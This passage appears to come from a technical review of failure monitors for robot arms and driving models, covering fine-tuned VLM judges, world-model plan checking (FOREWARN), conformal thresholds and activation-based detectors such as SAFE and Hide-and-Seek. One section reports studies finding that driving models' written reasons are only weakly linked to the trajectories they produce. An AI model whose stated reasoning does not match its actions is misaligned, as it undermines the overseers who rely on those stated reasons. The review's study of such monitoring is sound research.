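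Fine-tuning turned a poor judge into one that identified failure types better than any prompted model except Astra, at about a thirtieth of Astra's running cost. However, the training and test data came from the same policy and benchmarks, and only whole episodes were held out. The test therefore measures performance on familiar tasks, whereas FailBench mostly uses unfamiliar ones.

The tuned model also seems to have learned Astra's strictness. Both withheld the label "achieved" from nearly half of the actions that people had judged successful, far more than Sol or Opus did. Some of the human judgments may be wrong, since people accepted most of Astra's verdicts when they reviewed the disputed actions. But if one action in ten fails, then in 1,000 actions the model would flag 87 of the 100 failures and about 400 of the 900 successes. Even if half of the test's apparent false alarms were really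 mislabeled failures, which would halve the false positive rate, the model would still raise about 200 false alarms, more than twice the number of correct flags.

Without the stated purpose of each action, Astra's accuracy on outcomes fell from 79% to 25%, mostly because it labelled actions as unverifiable. A tuned monitor that receives only images may have the same difficulty.

### Losing ability on unfamiliar scenes

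The main objection to fine-tuning, raised by Sinha and colleagues, is that it can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. This concern predates these monitors. Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that retraining all the weights of an image model, compared with training only its last layer, often made the model more accurate on images like its training data but less accurate on different ones.

Pacaud and colleagues found a similar effect in failure detection when they fine-tuned the same model on simulated failures, on failures made from real recordings, and on both. The last three columns give results on sets of real-world failures from sources outside the training data.

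| Training data | Simulated failures | Altered real recordings | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 69% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 82% | 70% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real only | 65% | 86% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Fine-tuning on simulated failures alone raised the monitor's accuracy by 17 points in the simulator but lowered it by 9 points on RoboVQA. Fine-tuning on real recordings alone lowered accuracy by 5 points on UR5-Fail. Fine-tuning on both raised accuracy in every test. Mixing sources is therefore a good way to avoid these losses, though the FailBench results show that even this mixture was too narrow for a wider range of robots.

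AHA's mixture was meant instead to preserve general abilities. On five standard tests of questions about images, AHA scored on average 1.6 points below a comparable model without the failure training. The loss is small, but Duan and colleagues did not train a version without the general examples, so it isn't clear how much these helped. Ordinary questions about images also don't test whether the model can still recognise a strange danger. A team should test this with a set of unusual scenes, such as the truck carrying traffic lights, before and after tuning.

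Training only some of the weights limits how far a model can change, but fine-tuning can still make it perform worse. Guardian and I-FailSense both used LoRA, and both did worse on FailBench than the models they started from. The small number of weights that LoRA adds can be enough to make a model answer "failure" too readily.

Weight averaging is a further option. It gives each weight a value between its old and new ones. With LoRA this needs no more training, because

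*W* + *αBA*

is the original model when *α* is 0, the tuned model when *α* is 1 and a blend in between. A team can try several values on familiar and unfamiliar scenes and choose the best compromise. AHA, I-FailSense and Guardian did not use this technique, so its benefit for robot monitors remains a reasonable guess.

Another way to limit the damage is to run the untuned model alongside the tuned one and let either raise an alarm. The untuned model could still recognise a fire if the tuned one had become worse at it. But the pair would raise the false alarms of both models, so it is suitable only as a first-stage check.

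### Learning one robot's failures

A model can learn from synthetic failures what a failure looks like, but not which failures a given robot is prone to. FailGen produces a slipped object whenever the simulator allows one, even if a real gripper rarely drops things. Most of the detectors described so far judge a step after the robot has finished it. General training may be enough for this, since an empty gripper looks much the same on many robots. But a monitor that has to warn before the arm moves needs information about how that arm usually performs in similar scenes.

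*RoboMonitor*, by Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) at Siemens, comes closer to training on the system's own data. It learns in two stages. The first uses 25 hours of existing recordings from robot policy development, without failure labels. The model learns to predict how the camera view will change after the robot's recorded commands, and to infer the commands from the change. The second stage uses 52 or 100 episodes from the four tasks the monitor will watch, labelled throughout with the phase of the task, any failure and whether the task is complete. In operation, the monitor receives only the instruction and the camera images.

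The researchers compared it with tuned versions of the general model Qwen3-VL and of Robometer, a model that had already learned from successful and failed runs on other robots. They also compared it with Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which received labelled examples in its prompt. Average precision, in the last column, combines results across all alarm thresholds. It would be 100% if every failure received a higher score than every normal moment.

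| Monitor | Labelled episodes for tuning | Phase correct | Average precision on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, prompted | – | 74.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, tuned | 52 | 86.8% | 46.4% |
| Robometer, tuned | 52 | 88.8% | 59.4% |
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93.1% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, tuned | 100 | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Robometer, tuned | 100 | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| RoboMonitor | 100 | 93.6% | 72.0% |

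All the tuned models in the table beat a prompted model that Google had released only about two months earlier. This is the best evidence here that a modest amount of data from the monitored tasks can help a monitor more than a stronger general model does. The evidence comes from one benchmark of 66 episodes and no new tasks, with two training runs for each tuned model.

With 52 episodes, RoboMonitor tracked the phases of the task very well but was no better than Qwen3-VL at detecting failures. Its recordings mostly showed normal operation, so it could learn how the task should proceed but saw few examples of failure. Robometer detected failures best at this stage, probably because it had been trained on failed runs from elsewhere. Such data may therefore be a useful starting point when a team has recorded few failures of its own. With 100 episodes, RoboMonitor overtook Robometer.

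How the labels are used also matters. When the researchers tuned Qwen3-VL only on the last moment of each video window, its average precision on failures was 30.3%, lower than the prompted Gemini model's. It rose to 46.4% when they trained the model on every labelled moment and penalised verdicts that flickered between neighbouring moments.

In 40 trials on real robot arms that packed reels of components, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate of 61% to 94%. It caused no false recovery attempts in these trials or in 40 simulated ones. The failures were already under way when RoboMonitor detected them, so the results don't show whether it could have predicted them from the scene beforehand.

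To teach a monitor to do that, the canteen team would save an image from before each reach and label it with the outcome. The model could then learn that reaches for clear glasses lit from the side often miss. But if most of the side-lit trials took place at one table by the window, it could learn to associate misses with that table instead. The team should therefore vary the table, the light and the type of cup separately, and include successes under each condition. The 14 glass failures in the example description are too few for this.

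The proportion of failures in the training data also matters. Du and colleagues used three failed actions for every successful one, although only 4% to 27% of actions had failed, depending on the benchmark. Extra failures help a model learn what failures look like, but they can also lead it to overestimate how common failures are. A team building a monitor can correct for this by setting the alarm threshold on a separate set of runs with the usual mix of successes and failures.

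Training examples need the same version labels as stored scenes so that, after an update, the team can rerun a sample before retraining the monitor.

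## Letting the monitor judge planned actions and their predicted results

Fine-tuning can teach a monitor that an arm often misses clear glasses, but a monitor that sees only the scene still has to guess whether the arm is about to reach for one. Suppose an opaque cup and a clear glass stand side by side on a canteen table. The example robot fails 2% of the time with the cup and 35% of the time with the glass. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the monitor can tell which rate applies only from the planned action.

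Joint reasoning therefore gives the monitor the machine's state and planned actions as well as the scene. A program can write the state into the prompt as a few readings, such as the arm's position or a vehicle's speed. Planned actions are harder to convey. If a planner chooses between named manoeuvres, a program can copy the name into the prompt, but a learned policy usually produces only numbers.

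### Why raw motor commands mean little to a language model

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm whose policy proposes 64-step plans. Each step sets the gripper's position and orientation with seven numbers, so a plan contains at least 448 numbers. These don't directly show whether the gripper will close on a cup's handle or knock the cup over, because that also depends on where the cup is and how it moves when touched. Vision-language models are trained mainly on images and text and get little training in predicting such outcomes from a plan.

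The researchers measured the difficulty by asking models to describe what a plan would do, for example "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model from Meta, on two kinds of input. One was the current image with the planned actions written as text. The other was the output of a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. They also tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

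| Input | Model | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Current image and actions as text | Llama, fine-tuned | 37% |
| Predicted states from the world model | Llama, fine-tuned | 82% |
| States computed from the real later images | Llama, fine-tuned | 85% |
| Images drawn from the predicted states | GPT-4o | 35% |
| Real later images | GPT-4o | 52% |

Predicting the outcome separately more than doubled the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the training setup, since the version that read actions as text was trained with lower numerical precision, a smaller batch size and a lower learning rate. But the gap is large, and that version's prompt also included hints about how to interpret the numbers.

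A different problem is that GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, often failed to identify how the gripper had touched the object, even after the event. It scored 52% on real images. Newer models may do better.

### FOREWARN step by step

The method that reached 82% is called FOREWARN. It chooses between plans before the robot moves, in four steps.

1. **Sample.** The policy proposes 100 plans for the current scene. A program groups similar motions together and reduces them to six candidates.
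2. **Predict.** The world model compresses the current camera images into a short vector, called a latent state, and computes how each candidate would change it over the next 64 steps.
3. **Translate.** An added layer converts every fourth predicted state into a form that Llama can process in place of an image. Llama then describes each candidate's outcome in a sentence.
4. **Choose.** The same model receives the six sentences and the task instruction, and picks the plan that fits best.

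In symbols, the ideal choice is

*a*\* = argmax over *aᵢ* of E[*R*(*oᵢ*; *ℓ*)].

Here *aᵢ* is a candidate plan, *oᵢ* is the sequence of observations that would follow from it, and *ℓ* is the task instruction. *R* measures how well the outcome fits the instruction, and E averages over the different ways the same plan could turn out. The robot can't observe these futures in advance, so FOREWARN uses

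*a*\* = argmax over *aᵢ* of *R*(*T*(*zᵢ*); *ℓ*), where *zᵢ* = *f*(*z*₀, *aᵢ*).

The world model *f* computes the predicted states *zᵢ* from the current state *z*₀ and the plan, and *T* translates these states into a sentence. The language model replaces *R*, but it picks a sentence instead of calculating a score. There is no longer an average because the researchers used only the most likely future for each plan.

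For each task, they collected 100 demonstrations, which they also used to train the policy, and 250 runs by the policy itself. They used 300 of these recordings to train the world model and 50 to test it. Without the failures in the policy's runs, the world model would have had little basis for predicting a knocked-over cup. People wrote the descriptions used to train Llama. LoRA, the fine-tuning method described earlier, trained a number of weights equal to about 0.27% of the model's total.

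The robot had to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps and move a fork into a bowl. Each task had a familiar instruction and a new one that changed which behaviour was right. The new cup instruction, for example, included a warning that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grasp the rim. The table gives success rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Method | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
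|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20% | 40% |
| FOREWARN | 73% | 70% |
| Llama choosing directly from predicted states, without sentences | 57% | 33% |
| Small classifier of predicted states | 73% | 10% |
| Llama given actions as text | 27% | 33% |

Wu and colleagues claim a gain of more than 30% over the policy alone. The gain was 50 to 60 percentage points on each familiar task and exactly 30 on each new one. They also claim a lead of about 40% over language-model methods that do not separate prediction from judgment. This fits the average lead of 42 points over the version that received actions as text.

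The published error margins correspond to ten trials for each task and instruction, although the paper reports 20. With ten trials, a 70% success rate is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. The overall gain over the policy is too large to dismiss as chance, but the differences between individual tasks may be due to chance.

The small classifier did exactly as well as FOREWARN on familiar instructions, so the language model added nothing to the success rate there. The classifier almost always failed on new instructions because it never received them and had learned which outcomes were good under the old ones. Llama also did badly when it received the new instructions but did not describe outcomes in sentences. Writing the outcome out as text apparently lets the model use its general knowledge, such as the fact that oily handles are slippery. A team whose robot always does the same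 job may not need the language model.

FOREWARN can also work as a monitor by judging a single plan. On the cup and bag tasks, it flagged 89% of bad plans and 24% of good ones under familiar instructions, and 78% and 27% under new ones. These false positive rates are too high for a monitor that stops the robot at each alarm. They do less harm when the robot has several plans, because if the monitor rejects a good one, the robot may just use another.

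The whole process takes 3.7 seconds, of which the world model uses 0.1. At the robot's stated rate of 15 commands a second, a 64-step plan lasts about 4.3 seconds, so choosing a plan takes nearly as long as carrying it out. That delay is acceptable before a robot arm reaches for a cup but too long for driving in traffic.

### When to act, ask or learn

FOREWARN assumes that at least one of the candidate plans is good. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a "none of the above" option and a rule for handling uncertainty. The rule uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps enough of a model's possible answers to include the right ones at a chosen rate.

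They set the rate at 85% and calibrated the rule on 80 cases, each with a starting scene and an instruction:

1. For each case, people mark every correct option at each phase of the task.
2. A program finds the lowest probability that the language model gave to any correct option and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model nearly missed a right answer.
3. The program sorts the 80 scores and takes the 69th smallest, because 81 × 0.85 rounds up to 69. Call this value *q*.
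4. In operation, the monitor keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

For example, if *q* were 0.7, the monitor would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If only one plan remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take control, and the policy later learns from the correction.

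Language models tend to be overconfident, so the rule has to keep many options to compensate, and the robot asks too often. The researchers reduce this by having the model first list what the user might mean. For the instruction "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model considers both a right-handed and a left-handed user. If every candidate plan uses the right-hand hole, the model then assigns some probability to "none of the above", because the user may be left-handed.

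On a real robot that placed a cup in one of two bins, the results for 20 ambiguous instructions were as follows.

| Method | Right action | Wrong action | Asked for help, rightly | Asked for help, needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN, not calibrated | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The same after learning from corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from eight wrong actions to two matters more for a monitor than the three extra successes. After learning, the robot succeeded more often but no longer asked for help when it was about to go wrong. The rise from two wrong actions to four could be due to chance.

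The method also needed less human control than two earlier ways of collecting corrections. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% and 16% for the earlier methods. Yuan and colleagues counted each question and its answer as one step, which favours a method that asks questions.

The 85% is an average over cases like those used for calibration, and the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions. It does not cover unfamiliar kinds of scenes, and it allows a correct option to be left out in 15% of cases. It also depends on the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them being correct. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer general model, wrote the descriptions without fine-tuning, but the experiment did not test whether it shares GPT-4o's difficulty with fine detail.

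### Predicting risk without a language model

ReAP, whose simple risk-labelling rule appeared earlier, also uses planned actions but produces only a risk score. Its detector estimates risk from the current images. Its predictor takes the same images and the next few actions, predicts the detector's internal representation of the later scene, and estimates that scene's risk. Either part can raise an alarm, and each has its own threshold, set on successful runs.

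Liu and colleagues mainly used a score that rewards early warnings:

score = ½ × (average of 1 − *t*/*T* over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm).

*T* is the length of the run and *t* the time of the first alarm. A missed failure counts as zero. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises one at the start of every run.

Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, ReAP scored from 0.65 to 0.78 and beat every other monitor tested, by 3% to 13%. On a real robot, it did best on the plate-stacking and cube-picking tasks, but a monitor that uses the policy's internal signals did better on cloth folding. The researchers tested how much the planned actions contributed in one of the simulated combinations.

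| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Detector alone (current images) | 0.671 |
| Predictor alone (current images and planned actions) | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.701 |
| Predictor, given actions from another run of the same task | 0.618 |
| Predictor, retrained with all actions set to zero | 0.520 |

The drop with another run's actions shows that the predictor uses the plan. But the combined monitor improved on the detector alone by only 0.03, probably because many of these failures were visible in the images early enough for the detector to catch them without looking ahead.

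The monitor's main advantage over FOREWARN is speed. On a data-centre GPU, the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. But the monitor has to learn from the policy's own successes and failures, and it can't explain an alarm or take account of a new instruction. It would suit a first stage that passes doubtful plans to a slower language model.

### Checking actions against a stated plan

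Some vision-language-action models write down what they will do before they do it. A monitor can read this description of the intended action, but the motion may not match it. In one example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote that it would pick up a tin of soup next, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

The SEAL method looks for an action sequence that matches the model's written plan. The model writes its next step and generates ten possible action sequences, and a simulator predicts the result of each. GPT-4o receives the written step, the image from the start of the episode and the predicted final image, and judges whether the sequence would achieve the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

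SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks in simulation. It beat the other methods by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar skills. In the hardest test, which changed the camera angle and the background, SEAL succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 percentage points ahead of the next best method. Having more candidates to choose from improved results, with diminishing returns, because the check can only select from what the model generates.

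These results are close to a best case because the predictor was the same simulator the robot was working in, so its forecasts were almost perfect. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. The check also uses no images from the middle of the motion, so it could pass a sequence in which the arm hits something but still finishes correctly.

A more basic limit is that an action can match the plan and still be unsafe. If the written step is to put a hot pan on a plastic tray, SEAL will help the robot do that. The plan needs a separate check against the scene and the capability description.

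### Driving models that give reasons

Several recent driving models write a reason and then produce a trajectory, the path the car will follow over the next few seconds. A typical reason is that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so the car will slow down. If such reasons were reliable, a monitor could read them to learn what the car has detected and what it will do.

Developers have tried to train driving models so that their reasoning agrees with their actions. *dVLM-AD* (2025) describes a model that refines the two together within a fixed format. It reports better agreement on two driving datasets, though this is the developers' own result. According to the overview in *Commit2Drive* (2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 has a training method that rewards such agreement. The same overview cites audits in which the reasoning of driving models was often only weakly connected to the trajectory.

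Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the connection by changing the text. They tested four models, AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They took the reason a model had written, altered its meaning, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. For example, they changed a reason for moving left into one for moving right. Any change of wording can shift the output slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

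effect = shift after changing the meaning − shift after the paraphrase.

Across models and benchmarks, the effect was small compared with that of blanking out the cameras. The researchers concluded that the reasons are only weakly coupled to the driving. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not been through reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers can reward agreement between the reasons and the driving. That stage does not seem to have solved the problem, since Alpamayo-1.5 had been through it.

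Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so almost any edit to a sentence would look small by comparison. A car that ignores a false sentence may also be driving well. If a pedestrian is in the road and someone changes the text to "the path ahead is clear", the safest response is to disregard it. The test therefore shows that a monitor can't rely on the written reason to predict the path, but not that these models drive badly.

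*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what should affect the car. Its 7,285 questions require a model to distinguish things affecting the car now, such as a green light, from things that soon could, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and from irrelevant things, such as a parked van. Of the ten driving models and three general models tested, the best answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance, which is about 46% for this mix of questions. Driving models did 2 to 34 points worse than the general models they were built on, another case of fine-tuning reducing a model's general ability.

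The driving models' answers also had no measurable relation to the accuracy of their trajectories, though with so few models a moderate relation could have gone unnoticed. When a question changed the scene, for example by turning a light red, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path. Good driving in recorded scenes therefore doesn't prove that a model understands them.

A monitor can still make limited use of the text by comparing the decision it states with the planned trajectory. Manalu and colleagues sorted the stated decisions by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and by direction (left, straight or right). A simple program can sort the planned trajectory the same way and report any mismatch as a warning sign. This check needs no world model and adds almost no delay, but passing it is weak evidence of safety, because the stated reason and the planned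 path can both be wrong.

The planned path is better evidence for the monitor's verdict than the reason given for that path, because the monitor can compare the path directly with the scene and the vehicle's known weaknesses.

### When the world model is wrong

A monitor that judges predicted results is only as good as the predictions. If the world model shows the gripper closing around a glass that it will actually miss, the language model will correctly describe the predicted grasp as successful and approve the plan.

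In FOREWARN's tests, the world model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, the descriptions were correct for 80%, and the final judgment was the most accurate, at 93% for familiar instructions. Wu and colleagues blame most of the system's failures on the world model and its limited training data. Their other figures support this less clearly, because the first two accuracies are almost equal and replacing the predictions with the real later images made the descriptions only three points more accurate. Both the world model and the descriptions seem to need improvement.

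FOREWARN's world model works from 64-by-64-pixel images, in which the edge of a clear glass may be invisible. It also predicts only the most likely future. The canteen robot picks up a clear glass successfully 65% of the time, so even a good world model would predict success at every attempt, and the monitor would never warn of the 35% that fail. A better design would sample several futures for each plan, count how many end badly, and compare that share with the recorded failure rate.

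Choosing between plans makes optimistic errors more harmful. Suppose that all six candidates will fail, and that the world model wrongly predicts success for each with a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan looks good is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

The language model will then tend to pick that plan, because it looks like the only good one. Adding candidates raises the chance of finding a good plan, but also of finding a misleading one.

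World models are also likely to be least accurate in scenes unlike their training data. A novelty detector can identify some of these scenes, and the monitor can then give the prediction less weight.

Two checks of the world model take little effort. A team can feed it actions from a different run and measure how much its prediction error rises. When Liu and colleagues did this, the error rose by only about 7%, which suggests that much of the forecast came from the current scene rather than the planned actions. The robot can also compare each prediction with what its cameras show after the action. If the predictions become less accurate, for instance after someone replaces the gripper, the team needs to retrain the world model before relying on its forecasts again.

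## Reading failure signals from inside the policy

A world model predicts what a plan will do without using the internal workings of the policy that made it. When the policy is a VLA, a monitor can also use its activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns a camera image into movement. A small classifier can learn which activation patterns tend to come before a failure, and may then raise an alarm before a camera would show anything wrong.

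### From activations to a failure score

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector of this kind that later studies use as a baseline. It works in five steps.

1. Run the policy on several tasks, save its activations at every step, and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Take the activations from the last layer, just before the network turns them into actions, and combine them into one vector per step, for instance by averaging.
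3. Train a small network to turn these vectors into a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the results. The other, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory and takes in the vectors in order. In both, every step of a failed run carries the label "failure".
4. Set an alarm threshold, using successful runs that the network did not train on.
5. In operation, raise an alarm when the score crosses the threshold.

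Training usually takes less than a minute, and each check adds less than a millisecond.

The researchers ran three openly available VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) 500 times each on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. They added 800 runs of another version of π0 in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and 780 runs of π0-FAST on a real arm, half of which failed. In each test they held back some tasks to see whether the detector would work on tasks it had not trained on.

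### A threshold that changes during the run

A single fixed threshold would suit these scores badly, because the score of a perfectly good run also changes as the run goes on. In SAFE-MLP it can only rise. SAFE therefore uses a form of conformal prediction that sets a separate threshold for each moment. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same method and give the formula:

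threshold at time *t* = *μₜ* + *h* × *σₜ*.

Here *μₜ* is the average score of successful runs at that moment, *σₜ* is the spread of those scores, and *h* is how many spreads above the average a run's score may go.

Suppose the canteen team wants false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs (all the numbers are invented). Some of its successful runs provide the averages and spreads, and nine others set *h*. For each of the nine, a program finds the furthest the score rose above the average, measured in spreads. From lowest to highest, the results are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3. The program sets *h* to the eighth result, 1.4, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.

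| | Reach | Grasp | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, successful runs | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Spread | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Threshold | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Score of a new run | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alarm | No | No | Yes |

A score of 0.45 is ordinary during the grasp, when successful runs vary a lot, but not during the lift. The false-alarm rate is 20% because a new successful run, if it is like the nine others, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and only the top two cause a false alarm.

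This rate applies to a whole run rather than a single check, which makes it easier to interpret than most of the false positive rates reported earlier. It can still be too high, since at 20% a robot with 400 successful pick-ups a day would raise up to 80 false alarms. The calculation also does not estimate how many failures the monitor will catch.

The argument fails if the new run differs from the calibration runs, as it does on a new task. In *SAFE*, the false alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five combinations of policy and test.

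### Results on new tasks

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for SAFE-MLP. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Policy and test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
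| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

On new tasks in simulation, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78. The best alternative, which compares distances to stored activations much like a novelty score, reached 0.74. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP again did better than the alternatives, but its score of 0.64 is too low to rely on. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

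*ActProbe* (2026) offers another explanation. It criticises detectors of this kind because a policy's activations mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small classifier may learn which scenes usually go badly. Consistent with this, SAFE predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO-10 after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved. Such early warnings are useful on familiar tasks but may not work on new ones.

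Anyone who repeats these tests in LIBERO should control for run length. The simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector that only measured elapsed time would get a perfect score. SAFE avoids this by comparing all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### Finding the moment of failure

If a robot grasps a carrot correctly but fails when putting it down, SAFE's training still treats the grasp as part of the failure. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark where each failed run on LIBERO-10 went wrong. The error came on average 40% of the way through the run for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, so a large share of the steps labelled as failures came before anything had gone wrong.

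Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, also needs only one label per run, but it uses the label differently. It first compares failed runs with successful ones and applies a penalty of

max(0, *m* − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where *m* is a margin. The penalty disappears once the worst moment of the failed run scores higher than the worst moment of the successful run by at least *m*. The network can reduce it by finding any one moment that gives the failure away. After 50 rounds of this, training adds another penalty. The program finds the sharpest rise in the score within each failed run, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

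On LIBERO-10, the researchers trained on 210 runs, calibrated on 35 and tested on 255, 150 of them from new tasks. They did the same on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, with the newer policy π0.5. They also collected 320 runs on a real arm, using one set of tasks with cubes and another with kitchen objects. The table shows balanced accuracy on new tasks.

| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
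|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real kitchen objects | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Each real-robot result comes from 40 runs of one new task, but the gain appears in all five tests, and a further experiment supports the explanation for it. When Park and colleagues put the failure label on every step and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 fell by about 19 points for both policies.

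The two studies report different timings for SAFE's alarms. *SAFE* reports that its method can detect failures before a person would. In Park and colleagues' tests, SAFE-MLP was late in three of four settings, by up to 27% of the run's length, while Hide-and-Seek's alarms came 2% to 8% of the run before the failure began. Part of the difference probably comes from how each study marked the start of a failure. SAFE's labellers marked the point where they would have stepped in, often after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed several grasps. Park and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to mark the earliest irreversible mistake, which will often be sooner. A detection delay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the start of the failure was marked.

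### Learning from successes alone

Both detectors need failed runs, which a team may not have for a new robot. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by predicting progress instead of failure. In a successful run of length *T*, the share of the task that remains at time *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*, so the labels can be computed from elapsed time and run length. A linear model with about 2,000 weights learns to estimate this share from the activations of one layer. At run time, the monitor compares the estimate with the share that would remain at that time in a successful run of average length.

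Suppose clearing a table normally takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of it remains, the robot is behind by 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

The researchers trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 runs by π0.5, half of them failures. SAFE had 300 failed runs as well.

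| Monitor | AUROC for whole runs | AUROC for single moments | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.79 | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.93 | 0.89 | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.92 | 0.85 | 37% | 72% |

The last two columns show results at a 5% false-alarm rate. The probe was almost as good as SAFE at separating good runs from bad ones, but it was worse at identifying the bad moments and missed about a third of the failures. On new tasks, it did as well as SAFE on whole runs (0.90).

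The probe's score includes elapsed time, so it would rise every second even if the probe's estimate never changed. A failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out, and the comparison did not include a plain timer, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.91 comes from the activations.

The real-robot results are harder to interpret. For single moments, the probe has the highest published average over six tasks, 0.78, but its six scores in the same table average 0.72. A detector that measures how unusual the activations are would rank first if its average were recalculated the same way, at 0.76 instead of the published 0.69. With 20 runs per task, the order could easily change in another test.

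### Comparison with vision-language models

Park and colleagues report a comparison with a prompted VLM, which *SAFE* does not. At each step, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, whether OpenVLA was failing. Qwen3-VL-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek reached 0.84 in about a millisecond.

The difference in speed is real, but the difference in accuracy has several causes. Hide-and-Seek had trained on the policy's own failures, and the prompted model had not. A run also counted as a failure if the prompted model flagged even one frame, which leads to many false alarms in a long run. A larger model might have done better.

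Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a fairer test by fine-tuning Robometer, the model trained on other robots' successes and failures, on the same runs as SAFE. Fine-tuning raised its score on whole runs from 0.78 to 0.92, which matched the detectors that use activations. Those detectors' advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from training on this policy's runs, not from access to its activations. Robometer still needed about half a second per check, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for the probe.

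The same kind of probe scored 0.93 when trained on activations from π0.5 and 0.88 when trained on activations from PaliGemma, the general VLM from which π0.5 was built. So a general model's activations already contain most of the signal, and training on robot actions adds a little. With Robometer's activations before fine-tuning, the score was only 0.61, which suggests that elapsed time alone doesn't explain the probe's results.

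### Putting a failure into words

A score of 0.45 is not enough for an operator to decide what to do. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A program then names a feature after a fact from a prepared list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close", but only if the fact holds almost every time the feature is active. The researchers check the names on other runs.

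Suppose the gripper closes too early and misses the bowl. An outside observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or simply closed too soon. If the policy's "about to close" feature is active but its "near the bowl" feature is not, the monitor reports that the policy closed too soon. A language model turns the features that contributed most to the alarm into a sentence.

Using named features did not reduce accuracy. With π0.5, they reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and caused half as many false alarms. The researchers also forced single features of OpenVLA to stay active while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 features that represented a direction of movement, the arm moved in that direction in at least 92% of steps, so the policy appears to act on these features.

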